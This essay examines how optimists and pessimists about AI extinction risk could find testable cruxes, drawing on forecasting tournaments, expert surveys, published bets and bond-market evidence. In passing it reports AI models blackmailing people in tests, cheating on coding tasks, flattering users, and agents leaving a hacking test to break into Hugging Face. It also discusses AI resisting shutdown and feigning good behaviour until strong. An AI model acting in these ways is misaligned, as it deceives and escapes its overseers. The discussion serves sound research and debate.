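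The eleven sceptics had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in that tournament. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. The eleven concerned participants were safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Most were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, or by the effective altruism community. The organisers wanted people who disagreed and could explain their views well, so neither group's figures represent any wider population.

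The sceptics and the concerned participants argued about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below a million, or its economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The sceptics first read a series of essays on why this century might be decisive. For eight weeks, the two groups debated on a private forum and met in pairs for video calls, where each person had to summarise the other's view before they looked for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

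Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Every two weeks, the organisers turned about eleven of the most promising into precise questions, most about whether an event would happen by 2030. Participants then estimated how likely each event was and what chance of catastrophe they would give if it happened.

Rosenberg and colleagues scored the questions in two ways. *Value of information* is how much the answer would change one person's estimate on average. *Value of discrimination* is how much it would change the gap between two people's estimates. Both measures account for how likely each answer is, so a question about a shocking but very improbable event scores poorly.

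An ideal crux would work as follows. An optimist thinks some event has a 5% chance of happening and a pessimist thinks it has an 80% chance, but they agree that the risk of catastrophe is 30% if it happens and 1% if it doesn't. Their overall estimates are then about 2% and 24%, and they will agree completely as soon as they learn the answer. (These numbers are invented.)

The participants found nothing like this. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown on its own. On average, the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

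Some questions mattered more to people individually. At least half of each group had a question roughly as informative as the ones in these examples from the report:

| Participant | Estimate now | If the event happens (20% chance) | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 6.2% | 29.7% |
| Sceptical | 1% | 3.37% | 0.41% |

The concerned participant's event is good news and the sceptic's is bad news. Both rows obey the averaging rule, and both describe someone whose answer would depend on what happened. But the two groups tended to need different evidence to change their minds. The concerned group's best questions were about alignment research, meaning work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Progress on many AI abilities and AI's effect on the economy in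 the next few years mattered little to either group, although people often argue about them.

### How little the groups converged

The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned group lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said this was because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously after the release of GPT-4. One of the three went from 60% to 30%. These three moved closer to the sceptics without being persuaded by them, and they should raise their estimates again if governments later do less than they expected.

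Other disputes also tend to persist after adversarial collaboration. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had tried it on whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. The AI participants' stubbornness is therefore weak evidence that anything unusual, such as money or fear, kept them from changing their minds.

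Most of the questions resolve in 2030. Something that must happen "by 2030" can happen early, but nobody can rule it out until the deadline passes. Even so, each year in which METR finds no AI able to survive on its own should make the concerned group less worried, though only slightly at first, because they expect most of the danger to come from later, more capable models.

### Differences of evidence or of motive

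One innocent explanation for the disagreement is that sceptics don't know the arguments. Field favours this explanation, and found that 63% of the AI experts surveyed had at most heard of instrumental convergence, one of the main reasons for expecting AI to resist control. Of those who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

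These differences are real, but familiarity with instrumental convergence accounts for only about 5% of the variation in whether respondents thought catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Field also gave each respondent one of four short texts at random: three warnings about technology, including one by Stuart Russell, and a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. None clearly changed what people believed.

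A few minutes' reading may be too little to change anyone's mind, but the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration spent 80 hours on the subject, and their median estimate of the risk rose by 0.02 percentage points. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so ignorance of the arguments can't be the main reason people like these sceptics disagree.

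Field's two clusters of opinion are harder to interpret. People who thought future AI would be a tool without goals also tended to think that they could switch it off and that the risks were overstated. All three answers could follow from a single theory, since a tool without goals has no reason to resist being switched off. The answers could also match because people joined a side and adopted its opinions.

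In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied guests on the Lex Fridman interview podcast to find out where arguments about AI risk diverge. They used several language models to break each guest's reasoning into premises, and sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and values. They then compared each optimistic argument about existential risk with each pessimistic one from a different speaker. Of 9,182 pairs, 7,526 contradicted each other, and the models traced these contradictions to their sources.

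| Kind of premise | Share of the premises in the arguments | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

*Definitions make up the rest.*

LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure. The first disagreement could become a crux that can be checked by a set date, but the second is much harder to test safely.

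The method has weaknesses. About three-quarters of the conclusions relied on at least one unstated premise that the models had to supply, although two human coders checked a sample of thirty speakers. Koçak and colleagues also say they make no claims about why speakers argue as they do, and that the reasoning people state may differ from the reasoning that privately led them to their opinions.

The dispute is mostly about causes and forecasts, but this doesn't show that it is about evidence rather than bias. As Kunda argued, people can reach the conclusion they want only where the evidence lets them, and the evidence constrains them least when the subject is the future. Honest people with different theories would disagree about forecasts, and so would biased people trying to sound reasonable. The results do count against the crudest accusations, that one side denies obvious facts or doesn't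 care if everyone dies.

The adversarial collaboration found that the two groups made similar forecasts about AI's abilities and long-term risks but disagreed greatly about timing. Both thought AI would probably surpass people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned 40%, to at least one of several terrible outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, such as extinction or the loss of half the population. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

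A critic could read motives into those dates, saying that the sceptics put the danger beyond their grandchildren's lifetimes for comfort and that the concerned put it in the middle of their own careers because that makes their work matter most. Both explanations are easy to invent and fit the dates equally well. Many sceptics also called their own estimates worryingly high, which people seeking comfort would be unlikely to do.

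Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to habits of thought that have nothing to do with AI. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned participants trusted such arguments more, and started from the fact that the arrival of humans had often wiped out less intelligent species. This suggests looking for motives by checking whether a sceptic also distrusts long theoretical arguments in other fields, such as economics or physics. If he does, the distrust is probably a general habit. If he objects to them only when they imply that AI is dangerous, he is applying a double standard. Likewise, a pessimist who trusts long arguments for danger should trust equally long arguments for safety.

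One of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own members would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that people expect peers who change their minds to have learned something important, but fear of standing out would produce the same result. Either way, a group whose members are all waiting for one another can be slow to respond to evidence.

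### The charge that doom is unfalsifiable

Sceptics sometimes complain that pessimists have no cruxes, because nothing short of survival after superintelligence could prove them wrong. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make this charge against Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The three founded Mechanize. (This Barnett is not the philosopher who discussed the sex of chickens.)

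Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that training gives AI systems strange goals that their makers didn't intend, and that a system more powerful than humanity would kill everyone while pursuing them. Barnett and colleagues ask for a prediction about weaker systems rather than a demonstration of hostile superintelligence, and argue that the theory fails to provide one. Millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a chatbot trained to sound friendly will sound friendly whatever its goals are. Barnett and colleagues reply that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might also be hiding a plan to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

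The comparison with the colleague is weaker than it looks, because we already know that very few people poison their colleagues, whereas the two sides disagree about how often a trained AI ends up with dangerous goals. Still, Barnett and colleagues are right that friendly behaviour doesn't support a theory of hidden hostility just by being compatible with it.

On LessWrong, an online forum where many people worried about AI write, a user named S.K. replied to the essay almost line by line. S.K. argued that no existing model could take over or survive without people, so a hostile model would have nothing to gain by trying. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar point in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, warning that an AI might behave well while it was weak and turn on people only once it was strong enough to win. That was years before ChatGPT, so pessimists did not invent this explanation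 after chatbots turned out to be polite.

If that is right, we would be about equally likely to see no attempted takeover whether or not AI is dangerous, so the lack of one shouldn't change anyone's mind much. A theory that is hard to test can still be true, but it can't justify great confidence by itself, and Yudkowsky and Soares are very confident.

They also need to be consistent about what counts as evidence. Anyone who counts incidents as evidence for the theory would have to count their absence as evidence against it. Their online material lists incidents that they think support the theory, including models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks or flattered users excessively. Suppose such incidents had a 60% chance of occurring if AI is dangerous and a 40% chance if it isn't. Seeing them should raise a 20% estimate that AI is dangerous to about 27%, but seeing none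 should have lowered it to about 14%.

Pessimists can reasonably say that one case of blackmail by a model is more informative than one polite conversation. Companies train models to be agreeable, so a threat from one is surprising and therefore informative, a bit like a warning from the chip seller. But then each day without an incident should slightly lower their estimates of the danger, and over many days those reductions add up.

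Barnett and colleagues say the same incidents instead suggest that AI has human drives rather than alien ones, because blackmail, cheating and flattery are things people do. S.K. objects that some models have developed an unexplained fascination with spirals, and adds that human drives are not much comfort, given what some humans have done. Another reader pointed out that an AI's goals needn't be alien to be dangerous, only different from ours. That seems right about the danger in general, although Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends more on the goals being alien. Barnett and colleagues would have a stronger case if they had first described what an alien drive would look like, because almost any misbehaviour will resemble something a person has done.

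### The same demand on reassurance

Barnett and colleagues argue that companies make AI safe by releasing it, noticing problems and fixing them, as engineers did with cars and planes. They point out that OpenAI's models have become much easier to control over the years. But their theory also needs a crux, because the method counts as working both when a model behaves well and when it misbehaves and the company fixes it. Only a failure that nobody can fix would clearly count against the theory, and in the worst case no one would survive to draw that conclusion.

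An optimist could make the theory testable by choosing a known fault, such as cheating on coding tasks, and predicting that it will become half as common with each new generation of models. If it were just as common three generations later, he would have to lower his confidence by an amount he had stated in advance. He could do the same with the claim that AI will improve gradually by saying how large a jump between two models would count as sudden.

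Barnett and colleagues' essay makes one useful prediction, that there will be a long period between powerless AI and AI that could take over the world, when systems can resist control in some circumstances but not in others. They compare such systems to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't conquer the world. During this period, they say, people will see the problems and correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect those corrections to fail once AI is too strong to stop, when nobody gets a second try. The two sides could therefore agree that a fix worked on this year's models and still disagree about whether it will work on a superintelligence.

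Waiting until a particular date can't show that "AI will eventually kill everyone" is false or that "AI will never kill everyone" is true. Unless they add a deadline, people who make either claim can't be shown to be wrong while they are alive.

### A date for reconsidering

In the LessWrong essay *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine (2025) suggests that if the situation in January 2028 feels basically as it did in mid-2025, people should pause and seriously reconsider their focus on doom. Valentine compares talk of AI danger to a Shepard tone, a repeating sound that seems to rise forever, and suggests that some of the fear comes from very early emotional pain, which makes the world look terrifying.

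This is an argument from motive, and the essay offers no direct evidence for it. But Valentine avoids some of the usual mistakes by granting that the danger may be real, supporting Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and asking readers how they could tell that kind of fear from accurately perceiving danger. Naming the date early was meant to make it harder for anyone to explain 2028 away when it came.

Several readers objected to the date. One said that most people they knew who expected powerful AI soon thought it would most likely arrive between 2032 and 2037, so an uneventful 2028 wouldn't contradict them. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied that he had really expected powerful AI about that early, but now gave a 50% chance of its arriving by the end of 2028.

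The averaging rule shows that the same date can give one person much more reason to reconsider than another. Suppose two people both put the chance of catastrophe at 20%. The first thinks there is a 2% chance of it happening before 2028 and an 18% chance of it happening later. If 2028 arrives safely, she should lower her estimate only slightly, to about 18.4%. The second thinks the chance is 10% before 2028 and 10% after, so he should lower his to about 11%.

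Another reader objected that a delay shows only that powerful AI will take longer, and is little evidence of how dangerous it will be when it comes. This reader would be more reassured if, for example, AI needed even faster growth in computing power to keep improving, or progress in AI methods slowed despite widespread use of AI programmers. Those are proper cruxes, and people could start checking them before 2028.

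The proposal's vaguest condition, that the situation still resembles mid-2025, may cause the most trouble. By the end of 2026, AI had solved a famous mathematical problem and broken into real computer systems, so pessimists will probably say the condition has failed. But Valentine had predicted that things would go on *seeming* more and more dire without disaster arriving, and people who share that suspicion can say this is what has happened. In the discussion, Valentine accepted that few of the forecasts could be proved wrong as soon as the essay had assumed.

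### The break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Few people had said beforehand what such an event would mean.

The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration came closest. In 2023 they said theoretical arguments didn't persuade them but real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would. The break-in was a real demonstration of some ability, so one would expect at least some of them to be more worried now. Outsiders can't check, because the participants are anonymous in the published report, but the institute could ask them again.

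It also matters exactly what they had agreed to count. The METR question was about an AI that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Breaking into another company's computers could be a step towards that, but it doesn't settle the question by itself. A sceptic could fairly add that agents taking a hacking test are the ones most likely to hack something. A concerned participant could answer that the agents went outside the test, which is what people had been warning about. Both replies are reasonable, but they became available only after the event.

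The Mechanize founders predicted in November 2025 that some systems would be able to resist control before any could take over the world. The break-in fits that prediction fairly well, so they needn't count it against their view. It does test the other half of their claim, that people will notice such problems and correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is consistent with a break-in, but it would also have been consistent with a summer without such incidents.

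The best-known public reactions came from people who hadn't said in advance what would change their minds. Amodei explained only after the attack what had changed his mind about slowing down, and in his remarks Huang named no event that would worry him. Anthropic's pledge to halt development if it couldn't control the risks was closer to a crux, but the company dropped it.

Listeners can still apply the averaging rule after the break-in by asking what each person would have said if the agents had stayed inside the test. An optimist who would have cited their good behaviour as a sign of safety has to count the break-in as a sign of danger. A pessimist who would have said that the agents were only biding their time can't now present the break-in as strong support for his theory. People rarely answer this question about themselves honestly, so it is better to write the answers down beforehand.

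### Stating the other side's case

Someone who has no crux to offer may not understand what the other side believes. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed checking this with an *ideological Turing test*, named after Alan Turing's test of whether a judge can tell a machine from a person. An optimist writes the case for alarm as if she believed it. Judges who are alarmed then read her essay alongside essays by people who share their view, and try to pick out the impostor. If they can't, she passes. A pessimist takes the same test by writing the case for reassurance.

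Many experts would probably fail. Someone who has never heard of instrumental convergence can't give a convincing account of why a machine might resist being switched off. Field also found that safety researchers knew slightly less than others about some standard machine-learning methods, so they might struggle to sound like an engineer who thinks the danger is exaggerated. A person who fails may be rejecting something other than the opposing view, so listeners have a reason to give her rejection less weight, even if they know nothing about her salary.

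Passing is much less informative. Participants in the adversarial collaboration did a similar exercise, without judges trying to spot impostors, and summarised one another's arguments well. The two groups still finished at 20% and 0.12%, so at least one group was badly wrong about an argument it could describe accurately. Someone can explain an argument well even if bias affects how much weight he gives it. Barristers argue for whichever side hires them, and Yudkowsky's clever arguer could likewise pass for either box owner.

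The judges may also disagree about what the view is. One reader complained that Barnett and colleagues had attacked the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book instead of a better version that doesn't require the AI's goals to be alien. Another replied that Yudkowsky and Soares would reject that version as not theirs. Someone could therefore pass with one group of pessimists and fail with another, and a critic who answers the best argument for alarm may find that hardly any of his opponents hold it.

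## Bets and market prices

Someone who names a crux and then ignores the answer loses at most some reputation, but if he had bet on the answer and been wrong, he would lose money. A bet also requires both sides to agree on terms that a third person could judge, and others can infer a limit on each side's estimate from the odds they accept. Suppose an optimist and a pessimist bet on whether an AI system will cause a power cut affecting a million people before 2029. The pessimist pays $30 if it doesn't, and the optimist pays $70 if it does. If both are trying to make money, the pessimist must think the chance is above 30%, and the optimist must think it is below. Neither has revealed an exact estimate. The pessimist, for example, would take the same bet at 31% or at 95%.

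A bet makes bluffing expensive, but it may do little about wishful thinking, because a self-deceived optimist will happily bet on a comforting belief. In experiments by Engelmann and colleagues, larger prizes for accuracy barely reduced wishful thinking.

### Paying the pessimist first

An ordinary bet on extinction doesn't work. If the pessimist is right, nobody is left to pay her and she has no use for the money, so she can only lose. An optimist who offers her such a bet risks nothing, whatever odds he gives.

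The economist Bryan Caplan's solution, in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), is that "the optimist prepays the pessimist". The pessimist gets money now and can spend it while the world lasts. If the world survives to an agreed date, she pays back more than she received.

Caplan made a bet of this kind with Eliezer Yudkowsky in January 2017 and published the terms (Caplan, 2017). Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at once. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth", so he would win even if AI had permanently taken all power away from them, an outcome many researchers would count as an existential catastrophe.

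Financially, this is a loan. Money that doubles in 13 years grows by about 5.5% a year, and because of the inflation adjustment this is a real rate, meaning a rate on top of inflation. Suppose Yudkowsky discounts future money at 2% a year in real terms, leaving aside any chance of catastrophe. A certain payment of $200 in 2030 would then cost him the equivalent of about $155 in 2017. But he has to pay only if the world survives, so if *p* is the chance that it doesn't, he gains when

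*(1 − p) × $155 < $100*

This requires *p* to be above about 35%.

How likely Yudkowsky had to think the world was to end by 2030 for the bet to be worth taking depends on the interest rate he faces elsewhere. His taking it therefore doesn't show that he put the chance at one in three or higher. At a real rate of 4%, the threshold is about 17%. For someone who would have to borrow at 5.5% anyway, there is no threshold, because Caplan's loan is no more expensive than any other and comes with a small chance of never having to repay it. A pessimist with savings earning 2% should refuse the bet even if she thinks doom is very likely, because she can spend $100 of her savings instead and be only $129 poorer in 2030.

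The bet reveals no more about Caplan's beliefs than about Yudkowsky's. Caplan's alternative might have been to save the $100 at 2%, which would give him $129 in 2030 if the world survived and money he couldn't use if it didn't. Lending it at 5.5% is better than that however likely doom is, as long as he trusts Yudkowsky to repay. Caplan wrote that he saw it primarily as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. Ordinary borrowing isn't treated as evidence that the borrower expects the world to end, and the economist Scott Sumner, commenting on Caplan's announcement, asked how the bet differed from it and whether the end of the world would also cancel his mortgage.

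Yudkowsky also warned against reading much into the bet. He said in the comments that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one by betting against AlphaGo in its match with the Go champion Lee Sedol, while Caplan had won all of his. Yudkowsky decided, half jokingly, to exploit this pattern by betting Caplan that the world would end. He said the bet did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance on my part", but added that survival until 2030 had seemed the most he could reasonably ask for.

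In 2026 Caplan made a similar bet with Greg Colbourn, paying him $250 for an inflation-adjusted $500 if the world survives to 2030. The money doubles in less than four years, which is a real interest rate of at least 19%. At a 2% discount rate, Colbourn gains only if the chance of catastrophe by 2030 is above about 46%. Few people would borrow at 19% if they expected to repay, so his acceptance is better evidence that he believes catastrophe is likely than Yudkowsky's was. But someone might still risk $250 just to make a point.

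### Bets on how fast AI will improve

Most bets about AI are about its progress, which avoids the problem that nobody could collect on a bet that AI will end the world. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, by Paul Christiano (2022), sets out the terms of a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky on whether an AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025, provided it was built before that year's contest. Christiano gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky 16%. They staked no money, only "epistemic credit", Christiano's term for how much more seriously people should take the winner.

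Yudkowsky gave AI a 16% chance of winning gold and Christiano gave it 8%, so a gold would count 2 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favour. If AI failed in all four years, the ratio would be 92% to 84%, or about 1.1 to 1 in Christiano's favour. A listener who began by trusting them equally could then put about 67% of her trust in Yudkowsky after a gold, or about 52% in Christiano after four failures. Christiano later withdrew this recommendation because neither man had thought very carefully about the question and listeners had other evidence about them both.

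AI won gold at the International Math Olympiad in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won the bet. Even this fairly precise bet had problems with its terms. The contest it was based on required the AI's makers to release it publicly before the event, which Yudkowsky thought was irrelevant to whether the ability existed. In discussing the Manifold forecasting question *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano wrote that the biggest confusion was whether the deadline was the 2025 Olympiad or the end of that year.

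Christiano had said beforehand that a gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", in which AI improves very abruptly, from 30% to 50%. By the averaging rule, four years without a gold should have lowered the second figure only to about 28%. An abrupt takeoff would leave less time to correct mistakes, so the bet had some bearing on danger. But both men already took the danger seriously, and they had looked for a more central disagreement but found none they could settle. Yudkowsky suggested, for example, that a four-year doubling of the world economy before the world ended was more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but found it hard to write terms under which Yudkowsky could win a significant amount before the world ended.

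The sceptic Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, made their bet on 30 December 2024. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, including following the plot of a new film, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code and converting mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. Three of the tasks are to produce Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries, so Brundage can't win unless AI manages at least one of those.

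At these odds, Brundage should accept only if he thinks the chance of success is above about 91%. Marcus should accept if he thinks it is anywhere below that, so the bet reveals almost nothing about his estimate, and the announcement includes a warning not to infer his beliefs from the odds. Both men's promise to donate their full stakes whoever wins also weakens the evidence about Brundage. He gives away $20,000 whether he wins or loses, and the result changes only who chooses the charity.

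The bet still has a year to run. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. By Marcus's count, no system had completed more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. Both figures predate the mathematical breakthroughs of 2026, which Brundage could reasonably offer to the judges as Nobel-calibre discoveries. The judges have broad discretion over what qualifies.

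Neither outcome will show which man is right about danger, because they don't clearly disagree about it. Brundage expects very fast progress but isn't sure it is desirable, and thinks there should be "brakes". Marcus worries about fast progress without major advances in aligning AI with human values. Brundage's greater optimism about the technology doesn't imply greater optimism about safety.

A person can also lose a bet about how soon powerful AI will arrive and still believe it is unlikely to be catastrophic. In 2022 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who later helped to found Mechanize, offered an even bet against people who expected powerful AI soon. According to *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, they would win if no more than one of several milestones, such as a score above 90% on the MATH test, had occurred by January 2026. Barnett came to expect to lose,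 partly because he had underestimated how soon powerful AI would arrive and partly because he had chosen the milestones carelessly. In late 2025 he was still arguing that catastrophe was unlikely, which was consistent because the bet was not about whether powerful AI would be dangerous.

A reader of Caplan's 2017 announcement reported a small bet that came closer to that question. The reader had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, and Yudkowsky would owe $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone created a superintelligent AI that was not aligned with human values and the world survived. The bet could be tested only if someone built such an AI, so the pace of progress alone couldn't settle it. Even so, Yudkowsky might have accepted because he was almost certain that such an AI would destroy the world, or because he doubted that anyone would build one while he was alive to pay.

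### Honest reasons to refuse

Caplan says that nobody else tried to make the end-of-the-world bet with him between 2017 and 2026. He also says that AI "doomers" who took their own view seriously would be borrowing heavily to enjoy their final years, and he has never met one who claimed to be doing so. He is accusing them of insincerity, and for most of them the accusation is a poor one.

Most worried people should refuse the bet because the price is wrong. Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% is far below the 46% that Colbourn's terms require, and it has no 2030 deadline. Someone who gives catastrophe a 20% chance by then and borrows heavily has, by her own estimate, an 80% chance of ending up poorer and in debt. She may also prefer to spend her money on preventing the catastrophe. Caplan's complaint applies more strongly to people who are nearly certain that the end will come within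 a few years.

A larger stake would be better evidence of sincerity, but it would also make trust in repayment matter more. One reader of the 2017 announcement objected that betting a trivial sum is a poor way to show sincerity about the most important matters of the day. Another thought the main uncertainty was whether both men, or their estates, would remember to settle in 2030. If Caplan sees a 20% chance that he won't be repaid, his expected return falls from 5.5% a year to about 3.7%. A third reader pointed out that Yudkowsky's reliability as a borrower might depend on how strongly he believed in doom. A pessimist who expects the world to end has little reason to save for the repayment, so her sincerity could be a sensible reason for an optimist not to lend to her.

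Possible disagreements over terms are another good reason to decline a bet. The Olympiad bet needed years of clarification even though it was about a medal. A bet on whether AI had "caused" a disaster or "escaped control" would be much harder to judge, and a careful person might decide that $500 wasn't worth a quarrel in 2030.

Some people also object on moral grounds to gambling, or to making money from other people's deaths. One of Caplan's readers said he probably wouldn't make such a bet even after AI had killed its first million people, because it would be too depressing. An engineer at an AI company has another reason to decline bets about its models, since she may know things her opponent doesn't or be able to influence the result.

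Dishonest people can also give any of these reasons for refusing a bet. A listener can test the reasons by asking what terms the person would accept. Someone who objects to a 2030 deadline can propose 2040, and someone who doubts the judges can suggest others. If he objects to every version, he may not want his belief tested. If he bets freely on other subjects, such as elections, but has moral objections to betting on AI, he should explain why, whichever side he is on.

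### Other reasons to accept

People often bet for attention. Sumner thought the Caplan–Yudkowsky bet was fine as a way for two prominent intellectuals to put their predictions on record, but would otherwise be just a loan. In a business magazine article, *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) challenged Musk over his predictions. When Musk later predicted that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025, Marcus challenged him again. Marcus recounts in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* that a chief executive offered to raise the stake. The challenger gets publicity whether or not Musk replies. Half a million dollars is also so little to a billionaire that his silence would not be evidence of how confident he is.

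An unbroken record of wins doesn't prove that someone is well calibrated either. By 2017 Caplan had won every settled bet. One reader suggested that his real skill was finding people willing to make bad bets. Another said he would deserve little credit for winning $1,000 by betting ten economists $100 each that the dollar would avoid hyperinflation. Someone who takes only bets that he has a 95% chance of winning will win ten in a row about 60% of the time. Such a streak shows that he chooses his bets well, but not how often he is right on questions where he is 60% sure.

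### What interest rates might reveal

Caplan describes another wager in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*. Karnofsky, who helped found Open Philanthropy, wins $5,000 if AI changes the world dramatically, for better or worse, by the end of 2044. He expects a dramatic change but doesn't know whether it will be good or bad. Some economists think bond markets have been pricing a similar bet, with far more money involved.

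*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), argues that both rapid growth and extinction should raise real interest rates. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now. So do people who expect to be dead. In both cases, less money is available to lend, and borrowers have to pay more for it. The standard formula is

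*r = ρ + σg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the economic growth rate. *ρ* is how heavily people discount the future, which includes their chance of dying, and *σ* is how much they want to keep their spending steady over time. In an earlier essay, Chow and colleagues take *ρ* as 1% and *σ* as 1. Growth of 2% a year then gives a real interest rate of 3%, while the 30% growth that some people expect from advanced AI gives 31%.

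Actual rates were far lower. The real rate on 30-year American government bonds averaged 0.7% in 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%. In 2021 Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at −2.4%. Chow and colleagues conclude that either investors didn't expect transformative AI within 30 to 50 years, or they were badly wrong and anyone who knew better could make a fortune by betting that rates would rise.

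Low rates are weaker evidence against extinction than they first appear. In the formula, an annual risk of extinction simply adds to *ρ*, so it is easy to work out how much a given p(doom) should raise the interest rate if every investor believed it:

| Chance of extinction | Over the next | Increase in the real interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 years | 0.4 percentage points |
| 25% | 30 years | 1.0 |
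| 50% | 30 years | 2.3 |
| 10% | 10 years | 1.1 |
| 50% | 10 years | 7 |

An ageing population or a change in government borrowing could easily hide a 0.4-point increase in interest rates. The rates of 2022 suggest that investors as a group did not think doom was likely within a decade. But bond prices would have looked much the same if investors had agreed with many worried researchers that the chance was 10% by mid-century.

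The evidence for the formula is also much better for growth than for death. In data from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that the observations overlap and that growth in the four countries tends to move together. They found a similar pattern using surveys of expected inflation from 89 countries. They found almost no direct evidence on extinction, so they rely on studies of individuals. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in parts of Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

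But someone who fears AI may not behave like a person with a fatal diagnosis. She may plan as if she will survive, because her plans matter only if she does. Caplan's remark that doomers don't borrow weakens the case for using interest rates as reassurance. If even people convinced of doom keep saving as usual, rates could stay low no matter how frightened investors were.

Expected growth may not raise rates reliably either. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can take different forms. If people expect AI to produce treatments that add decades of healthy life but are expensive at first, they might save more to afford them, which would push rates down. Uncertainty could have the same effect, since people who don't know whether AI will make them rich or unemployed have a reason to save. But *Strategic Wealth Accumulation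 Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a world in which AI takes over workers' jobs and the income goes to households according to how wealthy they are when it arrives. In this model, competition for wealth beforehand raises interest rates substantially, which would make low rates harder to reconcile with a general expectation of powerful AI soon.

Another objection applies only to extinction. A trader who thinks the market underestimates growth can bet on higher interest rates and collect when growth arrives, but one who thinks it underestimates the risk of extinction profits only if other investors become frightened while there is still time to spend the money. If they notice the danger too late, she gains nothing from being right, so she has little reason to make a bet that would help correct the price. Share prices are no better a guide. Chow and colleagues point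 out that hopes of growth might raise them while fear of extinction lowered them, and that higher interest rates would make future profits worth less today.

### Bond yields after new models appear

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines how yields, the returns investors earn on bonds, changed around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If investors saw each release as a step towards either explosive growth or extinction, yields should have risen. They fell instead, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

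The fall was concentrated around 17 releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner. It was statistically significant over 15 trading days on each side of a release, but not clearly significant over 30 days once Andrews and Farboodi corrected for testing many bonds at once. They conclude that investors may take transformative AI seriously, because releases seem to move the prices of bonds with no direct connection to it.

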